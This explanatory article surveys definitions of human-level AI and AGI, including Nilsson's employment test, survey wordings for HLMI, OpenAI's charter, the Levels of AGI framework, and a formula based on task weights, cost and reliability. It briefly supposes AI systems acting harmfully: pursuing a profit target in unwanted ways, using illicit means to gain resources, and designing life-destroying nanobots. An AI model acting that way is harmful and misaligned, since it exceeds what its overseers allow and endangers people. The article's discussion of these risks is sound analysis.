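# Defining human-level AI by the work it can do

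## What "human-level" is supposed to mean

Human-level AI broadly means a machine that matches people across a wide range of cognitive, as opposed to physical, work. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that such a machine already existed, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, but neither defined it. They used the most common name for the idea, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. By some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Two people can therefore agree on everything they saw a system do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently.

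### Where the terms came from

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". His list, which appears in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, includes both mental and physical tasks, but most later definitions leave out the physical ones. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that this happened when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

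The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on military technology by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Writing about arms races, Gubrud argued that military production fully automated by advanced AI would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable, since each side would feel pressure to start building first. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine accounts of AGI and related ideas, reproduces his definition. It requires AI systems to rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", to be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The last requirement fits Gubrud's purpose, because the danger he described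 depends on whether machines can run arms production. The comparison with the brain adds nothing to that purpose, since a factory run by something much simpler would be just as dangerous.

The name spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too edgy because a chess program is real AI too. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls emailing friends for something better. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about the phrase but took it. He says in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that it lacked pizazz. He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only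 some years afterwards.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked that name partly because its opposite, "weak AI", is an ungracious label for a program like Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. "Strong AI" also already had a meaning in philosophy. John Searle had used it in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind", which is about what goes on inside the machine rather than how much it can do.

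"AGI" was also a complaint about the state of the field. Mitchell describes it as an attempt to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines after years in which researchers had focused on single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that separated colleagues doing serious work from those wasting their time. On either account, the term named a research direction, which can do without an exact boundary. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

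The other two terms are defined more explicitly. AI Impacts (2014), a group that studies the future of AI, explains "human-level AI" as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and lists the questions this leaves open, such as running costs and how close the reproduction has to be. Expert surveys use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The 2016 and 2022 surveys set the threshold by comparing machines with human workers on both quality and cost.

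"General" and "human-level" are different properties, though people now tend to conflate them. Musser reports two examples that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses to separate them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word in a text, were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them about almost anything. Agüera y Arcas thinks generality is what matters, so he dates AGI to those early models. Morris and colleagues reply that AGI also requires performance, so a model that can attempt mathematics or write code but is not reliably correct does not yet qualify. Their reply seems right at least for the phrase "human-level", since a system that attempts everything and gets most of it wrong does not match the people who do those things for a living.

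### What a thing does and what it consists of

A functional definition picks out a thing by what it does, and a structural definition by what it consists of or how it works inside. A clock, for example, can be defined functionally as something that shows the time. Sundials, pendulum clocks and quartz watches all fit that definition, although they have almost no parts in common. A clock can also be defined structurally, say as a device with a spring, gears and an escapement. That definition excludes the quartz watch but includes a mechanical clock that has stopped.

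Much of the disagreement about human-level AI resembles a disagreement over whether to define clocks by their mechanism or by their ability to tell the time. Defining them by mechanism excludes any clock of a new design. A definition based on telling the time requires a test, and a stopped clock can pass if it is checked at the right minute. Knowing the mechanism helps here, because someone who has seen the wheels turning has reason to expect the clock to be right tomorrow as well.

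Alan Turing proposed the first well-known functional criterion for machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his imitation game, a human judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to tell which is which. The more often the judge is wrong, the better the machine does. Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but set it aside because the answer depends on what people ordinarily mean by "machine" and "think", and he thought it absurd to settle that with an opinion poll. Bystanders can, however, observe the outcome of the game. Because the messages are typed, the judge has to rely on the machine's answers rather than its looks or voice.

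The imitation game has become a poor test of human-level AI. Morris and colleagues observe that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool, and that modern language models pass some versions of it. But like Turing, they separate the question of whether a machine thinks from the question of what it can do. They find the first question interesting, but consider a machine's capabilities easier to measure and more important for its effects on the world. Their first principle for any definition of AGI is therefore to focus on capabilities, not processes. They also set aside Searle's strong AI, which requires consciousness, because there is no scientific consensus on how to test for it.

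This is a practical argument, and it does not show that the inside of the machine is unimportant. Someone who employs bookkeepers has learned most of what they need once they know that a machine keeps accurate books, but they have learned little about whether it understands what money is. Morris and colleagues allow that better methods for inspecting models might one day support measures of process, which later definitions could then include.

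### Four kinds of definition

Most proposals belong to one of four kinds, or combine them.

- Definition by work: a system is human-level if it can do a stated range of tasks or jobs, however it is built. The best-known example is in OpenAI's charter, where the standard is economically valuable work.
- Definition by test: a system is human-level if it reaches a stated score on a fixed test or set of tests. Turing's game is the ancestor of these.
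- Definition by learning: what counts is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and not the stock of skills it already has. The roboticist Murray Shanahan's account of AGI leans this way, since he describes a system that is not specialised but can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person.
- Definition by architecture: a system needs a certain internal structure or process, such as a brain-like organisation or a world model (an internal representation of how things behave, which the system can use to predict what will happen next).

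Definitions based on work and tests are both functional, but a test stands in for a much larger body of performance that nobody has time to observe. Definitions based on architecture are structural. Learning is harder to classify. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as another capability that an observer can watch a system demonstrate. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, set a stricter standard when he told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet, and would have read far less than people have. An observer cannot verify this from the system's answers, because two systems with identical answers could have acquired their abilities differently.

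Definitions can also combine structural and functional criteria. Gubrud's has one structural criterion and two functional ones, so a machine could do everything he was worried about and still not count as AGI under his definition.

Some researchers think that no single threshold is useful. Goertzel, who popularized the name AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" on a scale that continues past it. Morris and colleagues would replace the single threshold with a series of levels, modeled on those used for self-driving cars. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. She argues that different problems require different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they are poor long-term planners.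 If Gopnik is right, the word "general" is hard to justify, but her objection is less of a problem for a definition by work, because one can count the tasks a machine does without assuming that a single ability lies behind them.

### What a definition is for

How good a definition of human-level AI is depends on its use. People who forecast AI need one that both sides of a bet will apply in the same way when they settle it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn the money into $1,000,000 over several months. This test suits forecasters because anyone can check the result by looking at a bank balance. But it makes a bad research goal. As Morris and colleagues point out, it targets only financial profit, and a system built to that target may pursue it in ways its makers never wanted.

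A research goal can be vague and still be useful. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) relays a press report in which Brockman calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". That is a reasonable description of a goal that gets a laboratory's staff working toward the same end. It would be useless in a contract, though, and OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft did include a trigger tied to AGI, which Brockman says no longer applies. When money depends on a term, each party has a reason to interpret it in its own favour, so a contract has to specify who decides and on what evidence.

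A law that refers to AGI also has to settle whom it covers. Mitchell points out that differing definitions could change how such policies apply in practice, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks no single regulation can fit all the definitions in use. Morris and colleagues distinguish AI that is capable of replacing workers from AI that has already replaced them. An economist who studies employment may well want the second definition, but it comes late for a regulator, because a rule based on it would take effect only after machines had displaced a given share of workers.

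AI Impacts gives an example of a machine that is human-level under one sensible definition but not under another. The machine can do everything a person does, but it costs ten billion dollars a year to run. No employer would hire it, so someone forecasting wages should not count it as human-level. Someone asking whether it might use illicit means to acquire resources should count it, because the danger exists even at that price. A forecast of the expensive machine cannot simply be converted into a forecast of a cheap one, and AI Impacts concludes that it is hard to say anything useful about the delay between them.

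### Models, harnesses, benchmarks and jaggedness

The meaning of "system" in these definitions is not always obvious. A model is the trained program, which takes text or images and produces an output. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

The harness can affect a score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests whether an AI can work out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that prompted the claims of September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent on it in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The higher-scoring harness let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the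 other discarded it after every move. A definition that sets a required score therefore also has to specify the harness, because the same model could meet the requirement in one harness and miss it in another.

Jaggedness means having abilities far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, observes that the best language models solve complex mathematical problems but struggle with some very dumb ones. The pattern predates language models. Moravec's paradox, from 1988, is that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and vice versa.

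A machine with a jagged profile does not reach human level in every skill at once. AI Impacts pointed out in 2014 that if a machine must be at least as good as a person at every mental skill, it will already be well ahead in many others by the time it catches up in its weakest, and will look "very super-human". If the definition requires only most skills, a machine could meet it sooner, perhaps much sooner, but could still have large gaps. How much those gaps matter depends on where they fall. A machine that beats people at nine tasks in ten but cannot do the tenth cannot take over any job in an office where every job includes some of that tenth task.

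## The case for defining it by the work a system can do

In his 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nils Nilsson, a leading figure in early AI research, proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). As examples, he chose 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, an online list of more than 1,500. They include financial examiner, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counselor. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), Nilsson showed the same 22 jobs to a class at Stanford and asked whether anyone could automate them.

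The employment test measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably, so partial success counts and no machine has to pass for a person. Nilsson expected some colleagues who were aiming for human-level AI to object that the test was far too hard. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since people do all of those jobs. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the test as harder than Goertzel's "robot college student" test, which a robot passes by enrolling at a university, taking classes as people do and earning a degree.

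Nilsson's reply works against a researcher who wants to claim the name without doing what it implies. But people do all of those jobs only collectively. Nobody is a competent paralegal, geographer, engine repairer and family counselor at once, so a machine that passed the full test would be far more versatile than any single person.

### How later wordings differ

For their survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom needed a definition that both enthusiasts and sceptics would accept. They thought "human-level intelligence" was elusive and would put some respondents off, and that established names such as AGI would associate the survey with particular groups. They therefore used a new term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for a machine able to do "most human professions" no worse than "a typical human" would.

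This is easier to meet than Nilsson's full test, because "most" replaces "all". Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have said whether "most" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do. A list of job titles counts geographers as much as retail salespeople, although far more people work in retail sales. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. The phrase allows a very weak reading, since a typical human has never practised law, and a machine could be a bad lawyer and still do better than them. The intended comparison is presumably with a typical member of the profession. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, reused the wording almost unchanged in his own poll, according to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*.

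Katja Grace and colleagues kept the term but set a much higher threshold. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines must now do every task rather than most professions, and do it better and more cheaply than humans rather than at least as well. They reasoned that cheaper machine labour across all tasks would have profound social consequences. A single task that machines can't do better and more cheaply is enough to rule out this kind of HLMI, so respondents are told, in the survey wording that AI Impacts reproduces, to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They are also told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

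OpenAI's charter sets two conditions for AGI. The systems must be "highly autonomous", and they must "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" adds a requirement to definitions based on output alone. A program that writes excellent contracts only while a lawyer directs every step might satisfy those definitions, but it would not count under the charter. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that economic value is a possible measure, but they doubt that it covers everything people mean by intelligence. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may show up in it only indirectly, for instance through book sales or a chief executive's success.

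OpenAI has not always used this wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work and gives an outside observer nothing to count. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), which maps the main disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI and how they bear on each other, defines HLMI as machines that can perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people perform, or can learn them quickly by human standards. This definition leaves out physical work, such as that of a roofer's helper or a dishwasher, and counts tasks the machines have yet to learn. The machines may also qualify "either individually or collectively",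 so a set of specialised programs could count as HLMI even if none of them is general.

Two other wordings show how far the thresholds can differ. The call for submissions behind *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) describes AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks, "at roughly human cost or less". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) requires transformative AI to do "every economically valuable task better than humans". A system that matched people at 95 per cent of tasks for the same price would probably meet the first threshold but clearly fail the second.

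### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues developed the most detailed capability-based definition, which they call Levels of AGI. They derive it from six principles.

1. A definition should focus on capabilities, not processes.
2. It should measure both generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can do, and performance, meaning how well it does them.
3. It should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not require physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
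4. It should focus on potential, not deployment. A system that can do the work qualifies even if laws or social objections keep it out of use.
5. It should use realistic tasks that people value, including for social or artistic reasons, even where these are harder to score than traditional benchmarks. The technical name for this is ecological validity.
6. It should describe a path with several levels, not a single endpoint.

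The third and fifth principles take the definition beyond paid work, since a system could earn credit for skills that no employer buys.

The framework is a grid of generality and performance. Generality is either narrow or general, where "general" means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. Performance has six levels. The table gives the performance required at each level and some of the systems that Morris and colleagues placed there in 2023. These examples are now of historical interest.

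| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
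| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

From level 2 upward, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A machine's written English, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids the problem with Müller and Bostrom's "typical human", because a machine that practises law has to match lawyers.

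A system's overall level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on a few. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall.

Morris and colleagues match the older definitions by Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. The OpenAI match is debatable because the company's charter doesn't specify a percentile. A system at the Competent level that did most jobs better than the median worker could also reasonably be said to "outperform humans".

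Autonomy, which is part of OpenAI's definition, has a separate six-level scale in this framework. The scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent that acts by itself. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people may still choose to use a very capable system as a tool. A system can therefore count as AGI even if it acts only when instructed.

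The grid defines performance precisely but leaves generality vague. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks to include or what proportion of them a system must master, and they propose no benchmark because they think a wider range of people should help design one. Two people who accept the framework could still place the same model at different levels.

### Changes of technique

A definition based on work does not depend on how engineers build AI, so it can outlast a change in methods. Müller and Bostrom's survey is good evidence for this. In 2012 and 2013, they asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, allowing more than one answer. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 per cent, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience with 42 per cent each. Artificial neural networks had 39.6 per cent, faster hardware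 37.3 per cent and large datasets 35.5 per cent. Today's language models are built mainly from those last three. A definition written around the leading answers could have ruled such models out before anyone had built them, whereas "most human professions" applies to them unchanged.

The respondents also disagreed about methods. Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) had the support of 46 per cent of the group from AGI conferences and none of the most-cited AI authors. Yet Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the methods people favoured and the dates they predicted. The definition did not require a shared theory of how to build HLMI, so people with very different theories could all forecast it. Nilsson likewise described six approaches to his students, from imitating the brain to educating a child-like program, and told them they would have to wait and see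 which succeeded.

By contrast, Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, defines a stage between narrow and general AI partly by technique. A system belongs to this stage to the extent that it performs competitively on diverse tasks with no hyperparameters set by people. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose when they train a model. Kriuk values the criterion because anyone can count the settings, and it may be a useful research target. But two systems could do the same jobs equally well and be rated differently because an engineer had tuned one of them, which would matter little to someone choosing between them for those jobs.

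A definition by work does depend on the economy. José Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, observes that AI displaces human labour more than it replaces it, as people move to new tasks such as setting goals for AI systems, monitoring them and preparing their training material. Machines might therefore master every job on Nilsson's 2005 list while many people worked in jobs that were not on it. A fixed list would gradually become a less meaningful test, and an updated one would change the standard as technology changed. This seems a smaller problem than being tied to a technique, because one can revise a list of jobs without abandoning the idea behind it.

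### Effects on jobs, science and safety

Another argument is that the consequences people care about come from what machines do. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives the economic version. Once machines can do all the essential tasks in production and research, people go from complementing machines to being substitutes for them, and they keep their jobs only as long as they cost less than the machines. Growth can then accelerate, because a society can keep adding computing power per person but not brains. Each step concerns tasks and costs, so the reasoning would hold equally for a neural network, a logic program or a simulated brain.

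However, AI could have large effects before it reaches human-level ability. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), some scholars began to use the term "transformative AI" because certain advanced systems might transform society without having human-level cognitive abilities. Some dangers also have little to do with general competence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* mentions an AI that designs nanobots able to wipe out life. It would have to succeed only once, so its running costs and its skill at other tasks would not matter. Morris and colleagues add that the order in which a system acquires skills may affect safety, since one that masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous well before it reaches the higher levels of general ability.

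A machine's abilities also don't fully determine how it will be used or how useful it will be. *The Economics of p(doom)* says that transformative AI would fully automate human labour "if implemented", and Hernández-Orallo separates what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do. Ernest Davis, also writing for the OECD, thinks measures of human-level ability may be entirely irrelevant to predicting how useful an AI will be, because new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Dishwashing, one of the jobs on Nilsson's list, is an example. A dishwashing machine cannot clear a table or scrub a pan, so it fails as a replacement for a human dishwasher, but restaurants that reorganised their kitchens around it need much less washing by hand.

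The argument from effects is therefore a good reason to look at what systems do, but a weaker reason to set the threshold at human level. It supports choosing tasks according to the effect in question. For instance, someone worried that AI will speed up its own development can ask whether it is human-level at AI research, without asking whether it can do unrelated work such as managing a hotel. AI Impacts also recognises this narrower use of "human-level".

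### What outsiders can check

Regulators, journalists and customers can give a system accounts to reconcile and check whether the result is right. They can rarely look inside the model, and even people with full access have no agreed way to recognise intelligence there. Müller and Bostrom chose a behavioural definition partly because they thought it unclear what constitutes intelligence or whether it can be measured along a single dimension.

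Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, reports that critics found Turing's test too behavioural, too focused on language and not grounded in the physical world. He calls it a paradox that this complaint requires even broader and harder tests. The employment test addresses part of the complaint, since a roofer's helper needs more than language. But the test is still entirely behavioural, so it cannot satisfy anyone who thinks a machine must also understand its work.

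The more practical difficulty is that behaviour is easy to check only when the task is small. Checking a sum takes seconds, while judging a marriage counselor could take months, and experts might still disagree. Morris and colleagues expect complex, open-ended tasks to be the most realistic and the hardest to benchmark.

Results also vary with the person using the system. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but say it might be only Competent in practice because most users could not write prompts that produced its best work. An outsider can check either level of performance, but has to say which one the definition refers to.

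### Judging machines as we judge people

People already judge each other's competence by performance. A hospital hires a surgeon based on training, references and past operations, without inspecting the surgeon's brain to see how the skill works. On this view, it would be inconsistent to accept such evidence for a person and reject it for a machine with an equally good record.

The comparison is less exact than it looks because, as Davis points out, the designers of human tests assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A bar exam can be short because the examiners do not need to check whether a future lawyer can recognise a joke or remember a client from one week to the next. A machine might pass the same exam without having either ability.

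So the argument justifies judging machines by what they do, but not on as little evidence as we need for people. A fair comparison also should not require machines to be perfect. Morris and colleagues note that individuals count as generally intelligent even though they do not perform consistently across all possible tasks.

### A list that can never be complete

If a machine needs more evidence than a person does, a critic can conclude that no amount would ever establish that it meets a definition based on work. Morris and colleagues accept that there is no complete list of the tasks a generally intelligent system could do, and people keep inventing new tasks.

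Morris and colleagues reply that testers can keep adding tasks to a benchmark. To show that a system falls short of a level, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. If the system passes the great majority of tasks, including the new ones, testers may treat it as general for practical purposes, because any undiscovered failures should be too specialised or unusual to matter. The required share would be very high but probably below 100 per cent, though Morris and colleagues do not specify an exact figure.

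Testers can use a random sample of tasks to estimate how often a system would fail across all relevant tasks. Suppose it would fail a fraction *f* of them, and testers draw *n* at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a system fails 5 per cent of tasks, its chance of a perfect score on 60 random tasks is 0.95^60, or slightly under 5 per cent. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the true failure rate is below 5 per cent. To support a limit of 1 per cent with the same confidence, testers need about 300 tasks. The number needed depends on how much failure they will tolerate and hardly at all on how many tasks exist, so an endless list of tasks doesn't make the definition unusable.

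Sampling cannot show that the remaining failures are harmless. A program that flew aircraft perfectly except when an engine failed could pass a random sample of flights, because engines seldom fail. Morris and colleagues are right to ignore rare failures when the consequences are small, but testers have to deliberately look for serious ones. The calculation also requires a defined set of tasks to draw from, such as Nilsson's list of more than 1,500 jobs. OpenAI's charter does not provide one, so 60 random samples of "economically valuable work" mean little until someone decides which kinds of work to include and how much weight to give each.

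## What a definition by work has to specify

A phrase like "most economically valuable work" leaves out details that decide whether a given system qualifies. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Two people need a few more details to apply a definition the same way, and a formula makes them easier to see.

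### The general form

A system *S* is human-level if the weighted share of tasks *t* in a task set *T* on which *S* performs at least as well as a comparator *h*, at no more than cost *c* and within time *d*, is at least *q*. In symbols, summing over every task *t* in *T*:

∑ *w*ₜ *p*ₜ ≥ *q*

- *S* is the system, including any harness around the model.
- *T* is the task set, meaning all the tasks that count.
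- *w*ₜ is the weight of task *t*. The weights add up to 1.
- *h* is the comparator, the person or group whose performance *S* has to match.
- *c* and *d* are the most that *S* may spend on a task and the longest it may take. They usually vary with the task, for instance as a multiple of what a person would need.
- *p*ₜ is 1 if *S* does task *t* as well as *h* within both limits, and 0 if it does not.
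- *q* is the required share, between 0 and 1.

If *T* contains four tasks of equal weight and *S* passes three, the sum is 0.75. *S* is human-level if *q* is 0.7 but not if *q* is 0.8.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) builds a formal definition from similar parts: a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them (which serves as the weights), a measure of performance, and a budget for computing, memory, time and outside tools. Majumdar argues that without these, a claim that something is AGI is undefined rather than false. One version of the definition averages the scores on all tasks, so a very high score in chess could make up for a very low one in legal drafting. Another version, closer to the formula above, uses the score that a system reaches on at least a given share of tasks, so the system has to do enough different things well.

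Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. In the formula, this can happen when a system only just passes. Suppose it passes 91 per cent of tasks by weight and *q* is 90 per cent. Moving 2 per cent of the weight from tasks it can do to tasks it can't brings it down to 89 per cent, which is too low to qualify. A system at 99 per cent would still qualify after the same change, with 97 per cent. The proof is therefore a good reason to distrust narrow passes, but not to abandon thresholds.

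### Which tasks, and how much each one counts

The task set could be everything people do, everything they do for pay, or only the non-physical part of either. Restricting it to paid work leaves out looking after one's own children, although a nanny's work counts. For paid work in the United States, the Department of Labor sponsors a ready-made list called O\*NET. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a version with 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs.

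Mouchel and colleagues measure "exposure", meaning whether access to AI could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. This isn't a definition of human-level AI, but they also have to weight tasks. A simple average would count a task a worker does twice a year as much as one they do all day, so Mouchel and colleagues weight each task by its estimated share of working time.

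Weighting by hours still treats an hour of a surgeon's time like an hour of a cleaner's. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) instead weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020. This suits questions about growth, where expensive work matters more. Counting hours or workers is better for estimating how many people might need a new job.

The choice of weights sometimes makes little difference. It makes none when *q* is 100 per cent, as in the HLMI surveys, because the system has to pass every task. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reruns an earlier measure of how suitable jobs are for machine learning and finds a correlation of 0.986 between the results with and without weighting tasks by importance. But those weights apply only within a job. Weighting by wages also changes how much one job counts against another,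 and pay varies a lot more between jobs.

### Whose performance, and on what share of tasks

The median adult, like Müller and Bostrom's "typical human", is a very low standard for skilled work. Higher standards include the median member of the profession, a member at the 90th percentile and the best person alive.

Davidson has used more than one comparator. New Savanna's *A useful definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence)* (2022) quotes an earlier definition of his, in which programs perform virtually any cognitive task "as well as any human". By 2023 his comparator was "a human professional". Read literally, the earlier wording requires programs to match the best mathematician and the best novelist, while the later wording requires them to match people who do mathematics or write novels for a living. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, who may know less than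 a professional about any given job.

A definition also has to specify what "at least as well" means. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser with haircuts that are much cheaper but slightly worse in some respects. If slightly worse work counts as failure, machines could replace everyone without ever being human-level. But if the test is what buyers prefer, many existing machines already pass, because people prefer their products to handmade ones. The formula avoids some of this by treating quality and cost separately, but someone still has to decide how much worse the work can be before the AI fails.

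A definition also has to specify the share, because "most" could mean anything above half. If it requires 100 per cent, trivial exceptions can stop AI from qualifying. AI Impacts gives the example of a few customers who prefer a human waiter, which would change almost nothing else. Some researchers prefer a scale to a single figure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for five levels of generality, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. Only the highest level requires all human cognitive tasks.

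### Cost, speed and reliability

Some definitions set no limit on cost, while the surveys require machines to be cheaper than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, falls in between, allowing up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour. A company would rarely pay that much for work its staff already do, but it might for work it cannot find staff to do.

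A cost limit can exclude many tasks from the definition. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that in some occupations, computer vision (software that interprets images) could technically do some of the tasks, but none would be economically viable to automate. A definition without a cost limit would count those tasks.

Speed matters most where an answer soon becomes worthless, as in a call to the emergency services. Few definitions mention speed, but FutureSearch includes it in comparing forecasts of when most purely cognitive labour will be "automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans".

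The formula also treats each task as either passed or failed, whereas a system may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. A complete definition therefore has to specify a success rate and whether it applies to each step or to the whole task. If a system gets each step of a twenty-step task right 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, it will complete the whole task about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). To complete the whole task 95 per cent of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.7 per cent of the time.

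Both conditions matter a lot. If the system catches and repairs nine out of ten of its own mistakes, only 0.5 per cent of steps are left with an error, and the chance of finishing correctly rises to about 90 per cent. Errors may also cluster, as when one misread instruction makes every later step wrong. Failures are then concentrated in a few attempts, and more of the others are free of errors. People also make mistakes at individual steps and check their work, so the fair comparison is between the system's success rate on the whole task and the comparator's, with each allowed to make corrections.

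### Possible, available or in use

A machine may be able to do a task in a laboratory years before any business uses it for that task. Davidson uses the word "readily" to set a standard between laboratory ability and actual use. AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and working practices, and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority. The definition doesn't require them to actually make the changes.

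He also separates performing tasks from automating them. Under his definition, a system is AGI if it can perform essentially all cognitive tasks, even if only one copy is running. He says AI could automate those tasks only if there is enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does them now. A world with a single copy could therefore have AGI and almost no change in employment.

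Mouchel and colleagues show that this setting can reverse a comparison between two indexes of exposure to AI. Some tasks are exposed only if someone first builds extra software or connects the AI to a company's internal systems. The usual index, which other researchers built in 2023, gives such tasks half credit. Mouchel and colleagues adjust one version of their own index to match observed use of Anthropic's Claude. That version counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index when such tasks get half credit, but more when they get none. They say that data can't determine the right amount of credit, because it depends on how much unrealised potential should count today.

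The table sets out the choices in three definitions.

| Setting | HLMI, in the wording that AI Impacts gives | Davidson's AGI | Forecasting Research Institute's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Every task, ignoring advantages of simply being human | Cognitive tasks | Economically useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations |
| Weights | Irrelevant, since every task must pass | Economic value in 2020 | None given |
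| Comparator | Human workers | A human professional | The 90th-percentile professional |
| Share | 100% | About 100% | At least 90% of tasks in every such occupation |
| Cost | Lower than for people | Low enough for adoption to be profitable | Up to 5 times human labour |
| Time per task | None given | None given | None given |
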